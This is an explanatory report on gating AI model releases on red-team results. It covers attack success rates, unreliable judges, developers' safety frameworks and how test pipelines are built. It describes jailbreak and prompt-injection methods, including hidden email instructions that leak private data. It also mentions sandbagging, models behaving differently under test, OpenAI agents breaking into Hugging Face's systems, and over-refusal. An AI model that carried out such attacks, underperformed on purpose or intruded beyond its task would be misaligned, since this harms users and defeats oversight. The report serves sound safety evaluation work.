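# Gating AI releases on adversarial test results, and publishing only the aggregate scores

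## What a release gate is and what it tests

A release gate is a rule that stops a new version of a product from moving towards release unless it achieves stated test results or a named person accepts the risk. Software teams commonly run such gates automatically. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, also use gates, with attacks among the tests. Staff, contractors or other models try to get harmful help from each candidate version, and the developer counts how many attempts work and holds the version back if too many do. Some developers run these tests every night. They usually publish the percentage of attacks that worked, but not the attacks themselves.

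### Attacks, safeguards and judges

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out how to make it fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that red teamers, unlike fixed tests, can tailor their attacks to the particular system. They target the model's safeguards, which are the measures that keep it from giving harmful help. Developers filter inputs and outputs, check users' accounts, and train models to refuse certain requests. They often combine several of these safeguards, so a filter may still stop an attack that gets past the model's own refusal.

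A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, divide a jailbreak into a plain harmful request and a transformation that rewrites the request so that the model will comply. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so an attacker who has found one does not have to start over for each new request.

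In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, while in a prompt injection it is someone else, who hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to redirect what it does for an unsuspecting user. Agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, are especially exposed. Scale AI, a company that tests models, lists text, audio, images, video and tool output among the ways an attack can reach an agent.

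Testers usually summarize the results as an attack success rate, the share of attacks judged to have worked. The rate is specific to the test set, the attempt budget (how many tries the attacker gets at each request) and the judge, which is the person or system that decides whether a response counts as a failure. Some judges are simple programs that look for stock refusal phrases and count every other response as a successful attack. Others are classifiers trained on categories of harm, or language models that apply a written rubric.

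These judges do not share a definition of harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that five developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took one from earlier work or left it to the judge. In the same study, a model asked for fake news wrote an obviously absurd story about pirates. Two automated judges flagged the story for violence and two others accepted it as parody, and an attack success rate depends on many such judgments.

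### From hand-written attacks to formal thresholds

Early testers wrote their attacks by hand, which was slow and limited how many failures they could find. The harm a missed failure could do was clear by 2016, when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexually charged messages to more than 50,000 followers. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, cited Tay as the kind of oversight they hoped to make rarer. In their method, developed largely at DeepMind, one language model wrote test questions, the target model answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. Half a million generated questions produced 18,444 offensive answers. In a post announcing the work, Perez and colleagues described the method as one of many tools developers would need. Later that year, Ganguli, Lovitt and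 colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, compared four types of model at three sizes. Models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. The team, at Anthropic, also released all 38,961 of its attacks for others to study.

In 2023, developers began to report their testing in system cards, which are published with a model and describe its tests and safeguards. OpenAI issued one for its image generator DALL-E 3 that year. Developers then began to set formal thresholds, committing in advance to add protections or withhold a model if tests showed that it had reached a stated level of danger. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated documents setting out such commitments in 2025. These commitments gave testing a formal role in deciding whether a model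 is released, but the thresholds mostly concern dangerous capabilities and seldom state what rate of successful attacks the developer will tolerate.

### How a gate works in ordinary software

Release gates are modeled on the automated pipeline that software teams use to deliver changes. Continuous Delivery's *Continuous Testing* describes the usual pipeline, in which every change to the code triggers a build that assembles the program and runs quick tests on its parts. The programmer learns within a few minutes whether they passed. A version that passes goes on to longer tests of the whole program, and if it passes those too, it is ready for release.

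A failure at any stage ends the run because, as the Software Sustainability Institute's *Continuous integration fail fast and fail first* explains, further inspection will not make a failed test pass, and somebody has to change the code. According to the essay *Self Testing Code*, when all the tests in a good suite pass, the team can be confident that the code has no substantial defects.

Both inferences depend on conditions that ordinary programs mostly meet. The same input gives the same output, so a failed test keeps failing until the code changes. The programmers can work out which kinds of input matter and write a test for each. And for most features, nobody is looking for an input the programmers missed, such as a salary that a payroll program will miscalculate.

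### Why a language model fits the gate badly

Repeatability is the first condition that language models fail to meet. A model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text and then picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same model can refuse a request once and answer it fully the next time. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that outputs from commercial services still vary with the setting at zero.

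Each harmful request is therefore better treated as having a probability of getting through than as passing or failing. Chouldechova and colleagues estimated these probabilities for 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat until the highest settings, while the probabilities for individual prompts spread out much more widely. Two versions of a model could then have the same average even though one fails reliably on a few requests and the other fails occasionally on many.

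Under these conditions, developers set a tolerated share of failures instead of stopping the build at the first one, since a failed test may pass on a rerun even though nobody has fixed anything. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a working example, built for an assistant that handles marketing questions. The gate measures five things: whether the assistant completes its tasks, keeps track of a long conversation, answers quickly enough, cites evidence, and resists unsafe or manipulative inputs. The assistant must pass at least 95% of the tests on the last measure, safety. A version that meets all five targets advances. The gate rejects a version if any measure falls below 70% of its target, and engineers decide what to do with anything in between.

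Over 38 runs, that gate rejected two versions, both because the assistant had stopped citing evidence. Maiorano found that the gate would have let both through without the evidence measure, so the safety measure stopped neither. The trial is good evidence that a gate with tolerances can catch a broken build, but much weaker evidence on whether it can catch a weakened safeguard, because no severe failure of that kind occurred.

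Testers also cannot list every possible input, because a general-purpose assistant accepts any text and harmful requests can take endless forms. Bengio and colleagues conclude that tests before release cannot anticipate every way a model will fail, and they cite research in which simple rewording got past safety training. A test set is therefore a sample, and passing it is evidence about how the model handles similar requests. How far that evidence generalizes depends on how the developer chose the sample.

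Finally, the attacker adapts. The DeepMind experiment showed the effect of this by changing the attacking model while keeping the same target. Questions from an attacker with no special training drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. When Perez and colleagues trained the attacking model by rewarding it for each offensive reply, the rate rose above 40%. The trained attacker had settled on one successful pattern, and 78% of its questions contained the same word. Each figure describes the chatbot together with one attacker, so neither is the chatbot's true failure rate. A developer who tests only with the weaker attacker will publish the smaller number in good faith.

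Automated gates are useful because running even an imperfect test on every version catches changes that a single round of expert testing before launch would miss. This benefit doesn't justify treating a pass as a sign that no substantial defect remains, which is how *Self Testing Code* treats it.

### Capability, safeguards and conduct

Developers use gates to settle three different questions, and published results do not always keep them apart.

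One kind of test measures capability, meaning what the model can do without its safeguards. These are called pre-mitigation tests. Testers give the model hard problems in fields such as biology or computer security, or they run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and without it. A high score is the worrying result. There are no safeguards to defeat, so testers have no attacks to count. The main threat to such a test is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability, as researchers have observed in experiments.

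Testers also check whether a model's safeguards hold under attack. They run these post-mitigation tests with the protections switched on and look for harmful answers that get through. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers' safety frameworks commonly require a capability test before safeguards are added and an assessment of the remaining risk afterwards, often informed by red teaming. This order makes sense because the harm a jailbreak can do depends on what the model knows. A jailbreak that could be grave in a model with expert knowledge of weapons would yield nothing useful about weapons from a model without such knowledge.

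The remaining question is whether the model itself misbehaves when given an ordinary task, for example by deceiving its user or taking unauthorised steps to finish the job. Researchers use the term misalignment for a model's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. Testers look for it by giving the model a task, with no harmful request and no adversary, and watching what it does. The results may not reflect real use, because models have become better at recognising tests and may behave differently in them.

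An attack success rate measures only how well safeguards work. A model with a low rate may still have dangerous knowledge behind a reliable filter, or it may resist every jailbreak yet cut corners when left alone with a long task. A successful prompt injection also counts as a safeguard failure, even though the model does the harmful act in the course of its work, because an outsider caused the act and a safeguard should have stopped it.

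An attack success rate describes only what the testers attacked. Scale AI distinguishes the bare model, the product built on it, and the wider system that includes users and their surroundings. A product may have filters that the bare model lacks, or tools that open new routes for an attack, so a rate measured on one does not carry over to the other. A developer can also lower the rate by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, and a model that refused everything would have a rate of zero. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, therefore needs its own measurement. Research papers often omit the wider check on usefulness. Only three of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed reported any measure of utility.

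### An assistant with a 3% limit

In a hypothetical case, a developer updates its assistant often and tests the current version every night on 500 harmful requests, 50 in each of ten categories such as fraud or weapons. The assistant gets each request once, and an automated judge marks the responses. One night, the assistant gives harmful help on 10 of the 500 requests, an attack success rate of 2%. The developer blocks release when the rate is above 3%, which means at least 16 failures, so this version passes.

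How comfortable that margin is depends partly on the judge. In a test of nearly the same size, Wan and colleagues attacked an open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 520 harmful requests and gave the same responses to eight automated judges. The judges' counts of successful attacks ranged from 10 (1.9%) to 40 (7.7%), and a human reader counted 26 (5%). Under a 3% limit, the model would have been released on the lowest count but held back on the highest count or the human's, so the choice of judge alone could reverse the decision. The human reader was one person applying one written criterion, and the model is small and old by current standards, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a developer's own tests.

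## Deciding what blocks a release

The assistant's 3% limit is a ceiling, the simplest rule a developer can set. A developer can also insist that each version do at least as well as the last, block a release over a single severe failure, or require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of capability. These rules catch different problems, so a developer may need more than one.

### Ceilings and comparisons

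With a ceiling, the developer commits to a number before anyone has seen the results. Bad results are then harder to explain away when a launch date is close, and outsiders have something definite to check. But the ceiling means little unless the test set, the number of attempts allowed and the judge stay fixed.

Comparing a new version with the previous one is less sensitive to the judge's errors than applying a fixed ceiling to the failure rate. If an automated judge misses a fifth of harmful answers, a true failure rate of 3.5% appears as 2.8% and could pass under the ceiling. The same judge would still show that a new version fails twice as often as the old one. Comparisons therefore suit nightly testing, where the developer mainly wants to know whether the day's changes weakened a safeguard.

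The drawback is that the previous version may not have been safe enough either. Small losses can also add up, because a developer has to allow some slack for chance. If each version may be half a percentage point worse than the one before, an assistant with a 2% failure rate can reach 7% after ten releases without failing the gate. Comparing every candidate with one fixed version, such as the last one that human experts attacked at length, prevents this drift. The average can also stay the same while the failures behind it change. Rerunning a fixed collection of past attacks, called a regression set, on each version shows whether any that had stopped working now work again.

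OpenAI uses a kind of comparison to decide which models need testing. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy on the most severe risks, applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, but to incremental updates only if their capabilities rise unexpectedly. This spares the company from repeating expensive tests after every small change, but it relies on someone noticing the rise.

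### Failures that block a release on their own

An average score counts every failure equally. Fifty of the assistant's 500 test requests concern weapons. A version that gave harmful help with 15 of those 50 but handled the other 450 requests perfectly would pass the gate, despite failing 30% of the weapons category. To prevent this, a developer can specify failures that block a release even if they happen once, such as giving usable help with a biological weapon.

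Zero tolerance, where a single failure blocks a release, makes sense for irreversible harms. It is awkward to apply when a model's answers vary between attempts, because the result depends on the number of attempts. A model that assists with such a harm once in a thousand attempts has about a 39% chance of failing a test of 500 attempts and a 95% chance of failing one of 3,000. More testing makes a developer more likely to block its own product, so the rule should also set a minimum amount of testing. A person should check each reported failure too, since one mistake by an automated judge could otherwise stop a release.

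### Why a ceiling needs a limit on refusals

All of these rules need a paired limit on over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything passes them. Suppose the assistant's developer adds 500 harmless requests and blocks any version that refuses more than 5% of them. An engineer then trains the assistant to be more cautious. Harmful answers fall from 10 to 2, but refusals of harmless requests rise from 15 to 90. The limit on refusals blocks the new version because it refuses 18% of the harmless requests, even though it does better against the ceiling on harmful answers.

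The harmless requests have to resemble the harmful ones, because an overcautious assistant will still help with recipes and holiday plans but may refuse to explain how a vaccine works or how to recognize a fraudulent email. A developer may also want different limits for different subjects, and accept more needless refusals about dangerous viruses than about tax.

### Capability levels at OpenAI

The rules so far concern how often safeguards fail. Another type sets a capability threshold above which a model needs strong safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced policies of this type in 2023, according to its own survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. This approach concentrates effort on the most dangerous models, but if the developer wrongly places a model below the threshold, it can be released without the extra protection.

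OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. Each has two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases such a model. A Critical model creates an unprecedented danger. In cybersecurity, this includes a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. For Critical models, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and a halt to further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

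These levels concern only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An assistant that readily helped with ordinary fraud could pass this gate, and OpenAI relies on other safety measures for these smaller harms.

OpenAI does use numbers in its decisions. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs those scores with other evidence, which may include attacks by human experts, to judge whether the model has reached the level. If it has, the group also judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI chooses a measure and a threshold for each safeguard, but the framework sets no general figure, such as a highest acceptable attack success rate. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows developers'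 safety practices, objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework was not much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance. This criticism of the safeguards half of the rule is fair, since two reasonable people could read the same report and disagree about whether the risk is small enough.

Judgment can also make a gate stricter than a score would. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It did not conclude that Astra had reached that level until September 1, in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, explains the reasoning. Some tests can show that a model lacks a capability but cannot prove that it has one, so OpenAI has treated models as having reached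 a capability level when it could not rule that out. Under a rule that required proof, Astra would have been classified below Critical for more than three weeks longer.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees those decisions. The leaders who make the final choice are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

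OpenAI may also lower its own safeguard requirements if a rival releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to confirm that the risk has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, find that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. The argument for this exception is that strict safeguards at one company achieve little if the same dangerous help is freely available elsewhere. But OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions hold, and it would do so under pressure from a competitor.

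In August 2026, OpenAI also announced that it would update the framework. The month before, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, connected the update to both the breach and Astra's approach to the Critical level. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the new version will combine monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment.

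Version 2, dated April 2025, appears to remain the latest published text. In it, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, a plan that Astra has made obsolete. The company's practice has moved ahead of its written policy in other ways too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes a safety review that a model must pass before employees can use it outside research, and another before its public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under version 2 the group receives a report on every covered model. The difference may be loose wording, but the new framework will have to make clear whether the group's review is optional.

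### Early warnings at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Developers find it hardest to classify a model that scores close to a threshold, so Google DeepMind and Anthropic have added further thresholds around it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risks, compared the two companies' tests in late 2025.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability levels, and the company attaches alert thresholds meant to give early warning that a model is approaching them. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but the company concluded that it had not reached the capability level itself. An alert gives the developer time to prepare safeguards but doesn't block a release by itself, so the decision still depends on how far the company judges the model to be from that level.

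Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. When the company assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 for biological risks, it asked at ASL-3 whether the model could help people with little expertise through the main steps of producing a threat, and at ASL-4 whether it could substantially speed up advanced research of the kind a state might conduct. A score below the rule-out threshold showed that a model lacked a capability, and one above the rule-in threshold showed that it had it. Scores in between required judgment. Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyberattacks at any level and instead kept assessing the risk, so no cyber score could trigger the policy's safeguards on its own.

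Both companies' thresholds are scores on capability tests, so they do not limit how many attacks on the safeguards may succeed. Both companies also revise their policies. METR's list of published policies gives version 3.0 for Google DeepMind and version 2.2 for Anthropic. Anthropic has since moved to version 3, so the thresholds it applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5 may no longer be current.

### The ceiling that xAI withdrew

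xAI, which develops the Grok models, did publish a numerical ceiling. In its framework of December 30, 2025, xAI (2025) made it a condition of deployment that a system answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A model that lied in 49% of those tests would have passed.

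The 1-in-20 rule was easy to understand but omitted much of what a reader would need to interpret it. An earlier version of the framework had the same limit, and AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that xAI had not specified whether it applied with or without jailbreaks. A model might refuse nearly every plain request yet answer most of them once an attacker disguised them, so the same figure could describe a strong safeguard or a very weak one. xAI's test set also included harmless queries about biology and chemistry, but the published rule covered only restricted queries and did not limit how often the model could refuse harmless ones.

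Having a numeric limit did not ensure that xAI applied it strictly. AI Lab Watch noted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the company had not disclosed whether it met the 1-in-20 limit. The rule contained no exception for a model's intended use, but xAI argued that the MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, raised no serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant.

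xAI no longer states either limit. In the framework that took effect on June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) promises to release a model only if the risks are acceptable, and it bases that decision on "an overall judgment" of the evidence. It refers to risk tiers and safety margins but gives no figures for them. The framework assigns staff to own particular risks without naming the person or body that makes the final decision, and xAI expects to change it significantly as its models improve. The old ceiling was a poor measure of safety, but an outsider with a similar set of questions could at least have tested whether Grok met it. Nobody outside xAI can run such a check on an overall judgment.

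### China's numerical standard

The Chinese government has set a release gate with published pass marks. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it as a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. It applies to services able to influence public opinion or mobilize people, according to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. It has a higher status than the February 2024 technical document it largely repeats, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), which came from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards.

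Providers build three banks of questions, update them at least once a month, and test a random sample from each.

| What the questions test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the content is acceptable | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
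| Whether the model answers what it should | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The standard's main text sets the 90% pass mark. The two limits on refusals are in an appendix of reference methods, while the main text only requires a service to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others.

The last row limits over-refusal. Its question bank must include at least 20 questions on each of several sensitive subjects, such as China's political system, history and ethnicity. A provider that blocked all talk of Chinese history would quickly reach the refusal limit. The subjects also reflect the standard's purpose. *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that China's standards express its leaders' concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. The 31 risks that count as failures include subversion,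 discrimination and copyright infringement, but the list does not name help with biological weapons or hacking.

The pass marks also average across very different failures, because the standard sets no separate pass mark for any category. A bank of the minimum size can contain as few as 50 questions about promoting terrorism or extremism, so a sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model could fail every one and still score 97.5%. In the must-refuse test, a category with the minimum of 20 questions would contribute about 12 to a sample of 300, and the pass mark allows 15 failures.

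The standard also sets no limit on the share of attacks that may succeed. Providers must watch for malicious inputs, but assessors check this by reading documents and logs. A high refusal rate on a prepared list of questions is therefore weak evidence of how a service would handle someone determined to get around its refusals. CSET also questions how closely companies will follow the guidelines while they are racing to release new models.

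### Legal duties to test in Europe and California

Neither the European Union nor California has set a pass mark of this kind. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them and to carry out and document adversarial testing, but it does not set the share of attacks a model must resist. A code of practice developed under the Act gives more detailed guidance, and both OpenAI and xAI have written frameworks that draw on it. Each company sets its own criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

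California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also relies on published frameworks, in which developers explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law's numerical thresholds define a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a far higher threshold, at thousands of casualties. When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks and the new framework as an account of how its practices fit the law.

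The changes at xAI show how much freedom these rules leave developers. The company presented its December 2025 framework, which included the 1-in-20 ceiling, as complying with the California law. Six months later it adopted the language of the European code and removed the ceiling. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out, legislation draws on and refers to these company documents, so developers are helping to write the standards by which regulators will judge them. A regulator can check whether a developer ran adversarial tests and followed its own procedure, but when that procedure ends in an overall judgment, no score would show that the developer should have held the model back.

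## Building the tests: on every change, every night and before release

Every test run follows the same steps, whether it takes five minutes or a week. The developer chooses harmful goals, turns them into attacks and sends the attacks to the product. A judge marks the responses to produce a score. Software stores the results, compares the score with the threshold, and then lets the version advance, blocks it or alerts a person.

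### The steps of a test run

The choice of goals limits what the tests can find, because no later step can reveal a failure on a subject nobody thought to test. Developers can start with their own rules on what a model must not do and divide them into narrower topics. Astroware AI did this for HaloGuard, a family of openly available classifiers that screen a chat assistant's inputs and outputs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes 29 policies on harmful requests, which the company split into 2,416 topics. It matched these with harmless requests on the same subjects, such as questions about fire investigation to go with requests about arson. Testing with both kinds can show whether a safeguard recognizes harm or only reacts to certain words.

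Developers need to check ready-made collections of harmful requests before relying on them. The HaloGuard team reviewed 1,420 cases in which its classifier had disagreed with public test sets, and concluded that the test set's label was wrong in 731 of them. The requests labeled harmful included one for a plan for world domination and one for a joke about men, and refusing to tell that joke is poor evidence of safety. The team was judging its own product's mistakes by its own rules, so it probably overcounted the test sets' errors.

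Once the goals are settled, the developer can select existing attacks or generate new ones. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.33 on AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection. Public sets cost little and allow comparisons between companies, but any developer can also train on them. Generated attacks are new, but rewriting a request can remove its harmful meaning. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise a set of harmful requests, then used an automated judge to confirm that the model's responses were still harmful.

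The software should send these attacks to the exact configuration that will ship, including the model's standing instructions, its filters and tools, and the languages and kinds of input it accepts. Small differences can change the score. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, violation rates tended to be slightly higher when users could see the model's reasoning, and relatively high when the input was an image. A text-only test with the reasoning hidden would have missed both effects. If engineers adjust a filter after the last run, the score is for a different configuration from the one being released.

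A judge then marks each response, and its errors can raise or lower the score. The software should store the response and verdict for every attempt, along with the versions of the model, the filters and the judge. A developer who later finds a fault in the judge can mark the old responses again without repeating the attacks.

Recording which safeguard failed also helps. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes tests of an assistant with one classifier on its input and another on its output. When an attack gets past both, the team assigns the failure to the input classifier if the request was recognizably harmful, and to the output classifier if the request looked acceptable and the harm appeared only in the response. A single success rate for the whole product would not show engineers which classifier to fix.

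The last step depends on how quickly someone can find the cause of a failure. When a test fails right after one engineer's change, the software can block that change automatically. A nightly failure may come from any of the day's changes or from chance, so it makes more sense to alert someone and hold the version until that person has looked into it.

### On every change

Engineers won't wait an hour to learn whether a small change is acceptable, so running time determines which tests belong at this stage. The gate Maiorano built for a marketing assistant ran each time engineers merged a change into the main code. It sent its tests one after another, and a typical run took just under seven minutes. Each additional test added about six seconds, so the 500 harmful requests in the example of the assistant with a 3% limit would take about 50 minutes.

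A regression set of past attacks fits the time available. Forty attacks, tried three times each, would take 12 minutes at the same pace, or much less if the software sent several at once. The developer should choose attacks that worked until engineers blocked them, including a few from every category of harm. Each attack should be repeated because the model may refuse it once by chance.

Maiorano's test bank was broader than a regression set, mixing ordinary tasks with long ones that needed several tools, trick questions meant to make the assistant invent facts, and attacks. Over four weeks it grew from 59 tests to 133, as the team added questions from staff use, failures the gate had caught, and newly written attacks. The share of tasks the assistant completed fell over the same period. Maiorano attributes the fall to harder questions rather than a worse assistant, but acknowledges that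 only experiments with a fixed set of questions could establish the cause.

The safety score was 97% in all nine runs of 59 tests and 96% in all eight runs of 106 tests. The assistant changed many times during those weeks, but the score changed only when the team changed the questions. A simple filter that nobody altered may have handled most of the attacks. It is also possible that the measure could not detect anything less than a collapse in safety. A developer who sees a score this steady can find out which is true by weakening a safeguard on purpose and checking whether the score drops.

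The gate also missed some faults. Maiorano gave a separate language model and two human reviewers 60 test cases, 40 that the gate had passed and 20 that it had rejected. The model rejected 9 of the 40, for faults such as invented product features and answers that broke off early. The gate had rejected the other 20 mostly for being slow, and the model found 13 of those acceptable. Each method checked for problems that the other did not, which is an argument for using both.

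### Every night

Overnight, a developer has time to cover every category, disguise each request in several ways, try each disguise more than once, and repeat the tests in other languages. But with ten disguises and five tries, the assistant's 500 requests become 25,000 conversations, which would take nearly 42 hours at Maiorano's pace, so the developer has to run many conversations at once or test a different sample each night. A fixed core of tests keeps the scores comparable from one night to the next.

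The rest of the nightly run can be used for automated red teaming, which searches for new failures. As in DeepMind's 2022 experiment, one language model attacks another and uses a judge's scores to improve its attacks. These attacks tend to converge on a single weakness, so developers start the search from many points, discard near-duplicates, or reward novelty.

Google's account of Gemini 2.5 describes such a system. The attackers and judges were Gemini models, and the attackers had access only to the target's replies. Google gave the attackers starting points drawn from its content policies, topics in the news and problems people had already reported. The system produced thousands of useful examples an hour for each area of concern. Google also used it to look for unhelpful answers, which gave some protection against making its models safer simply by making them refuse more.

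Against these attackers, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave dangerous content 43.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.3%. The rate of unhelpful answers also fell, from 8.9% to 6.1%. The smaller Flash models improved less steadily, and their rate of dangerous content rose slightly from 25.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attackers were trying to elicit dangerous content, so these figures do not estimate how often an ordinary user would receive it. Google gives no pass mark with the figures, so readers cannot tell what rate would have delayed a release.

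Using one family of models for every role is a weakness. An attacker built from Gemini may miss the same tricks that Gemini fails to detect, and a Gemini judge may accept the same bad answers that Gemini gives. Google partly offsets this by having people review the guidelines the models write for themselves.

Automation matters even more for prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that Google's testers found their first successful injections by hand. They soon could not keep up, because the model's answers varied between attempts and new versions arrived quickly. The tests in the Gemini 2.5 report gave the model access to a user's email. An attacker sent a message with hidden instructions to leak private details from an earlier conversation, and the attack succeeded if Gemini sent those details out when the user asked for a summary.

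Google automated three ways of writing the hidden instructions. It then tested the best result from each on 500 conversations that the attacking programs had not seen.

| How the program searched | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive wording, guided by the target's internal probabilities | 96.2% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 61.4% |
| Random text, guided by the target's internal probabilities | 84.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 63.8% |
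| Natural-language scenarios, guided only by the target's replies | 82.2% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 30.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was less resistant than Gemini 2.5 Flash to the two attacks that used internal probabilities, but more resistant to natural-language scenarios, the only one of the three attacks that an outsider without access to those probabilities could run. Google nevertheless concludes that Pro was less resistant. Gemini 2.0 Flash had also become easier to attack with natural-language scenarios while it grew more resistant to the other two attacks. A developer who ran only one of these attacks every night could have ranked the models in the wrong order or missed a serious decline.

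A more elaborate search does not always find more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes an initial system that revised each disguise repeatedly in response to feedback. It was dropped because it was not significantly better than asking a model to write the disguise once. That result concerns one collection of attacks, but it suggests that a developer should try the simple method before building the elaborate one.

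### Before release

People are slower than programs, but they can invent kinds of attack that no program is set up to look for, as Google's testers did when they found those first injections. A human expert can also build up a conversation over many messages and recognize when a technical answer would help someone cause harm. This work fits best in the weeks before a release, when the product is nearly final. Experts should be free to change their approach as they learn how the safeguards behave. The nightly run can then include the attacks they find.

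Google still uses this combination but publishes different figures from those it gave for Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a September model card, describes manual red teaming by specialists outside the development team. They found no egregious problems, and the model met Google's launch thresholds for child safety. The card gives no success rate for their attacks and no results from automated red teaming. Its numbers come from separate automated safety tests and show only how the model differed from its predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash.

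For Gemini 3.8 Flash, violations fell by 0.4 percentage points in the main text test but rose by 5.4 points in the multilingual test, and unjustified refusals rose by 1.1 points. Google calls the multilingual change a slight regression, and its reviewers found that the overwhelming majority of flagged answers were either false positives or not egregious. A strict rule that each version do at least as well as the last would have held the model back. Google's reviewers evidently had discretion to decide otherwise, and the card gives no threshold for an unacceptable rise.

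The multilingual result also shows why a developer should keep separate scores for different languages. The smaller HaloGuard 1.0 classifier had an even wider gap, wrongly flagging 68.5% of safe requests in Indic languages and 16.2% in a group of mainly European languages. An average across all languages would have made the Indic errors look like a moderate problem with the whole product.

Google did not repeat every test for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It had tested Gemini 3.7 Flash for the most severe risks and found that the model reached none of Google's capability thresholds. It judged that the new version had no meaningful new abilities in those areas, so it relied on the earlier result. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index dates the cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash within about six weeks of one another. At that pace, a full round of expert testing for every version would be hard to sustain.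 Relying on a predecessor's results is reasonable after one small change, but the developer needs to run a full test again before many small changes add up to a large one.

### Keeping training attacks out of the tests

A developer can train a model to resist a successful attack, or keep the attack to test whether later versions are safer. These uses conflict because once a model has trained on an attack, a refusal shows only that it learned from that training. Google says automated red teaming let it quickly create both evaluation and training sets for Gemini 2.5.

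Suppose the nightly run finds 40 attacks that work on the assistant. If the developer trains the model on all 40 and the next version resists them, nobody can tell whether the model has learned to recognize such attacks or only those 40 texts. The developer can find out by training on 20 and testing the new version on the other 20. If it still falls for 15 of those, it has learned very little that will help against a real attacker.

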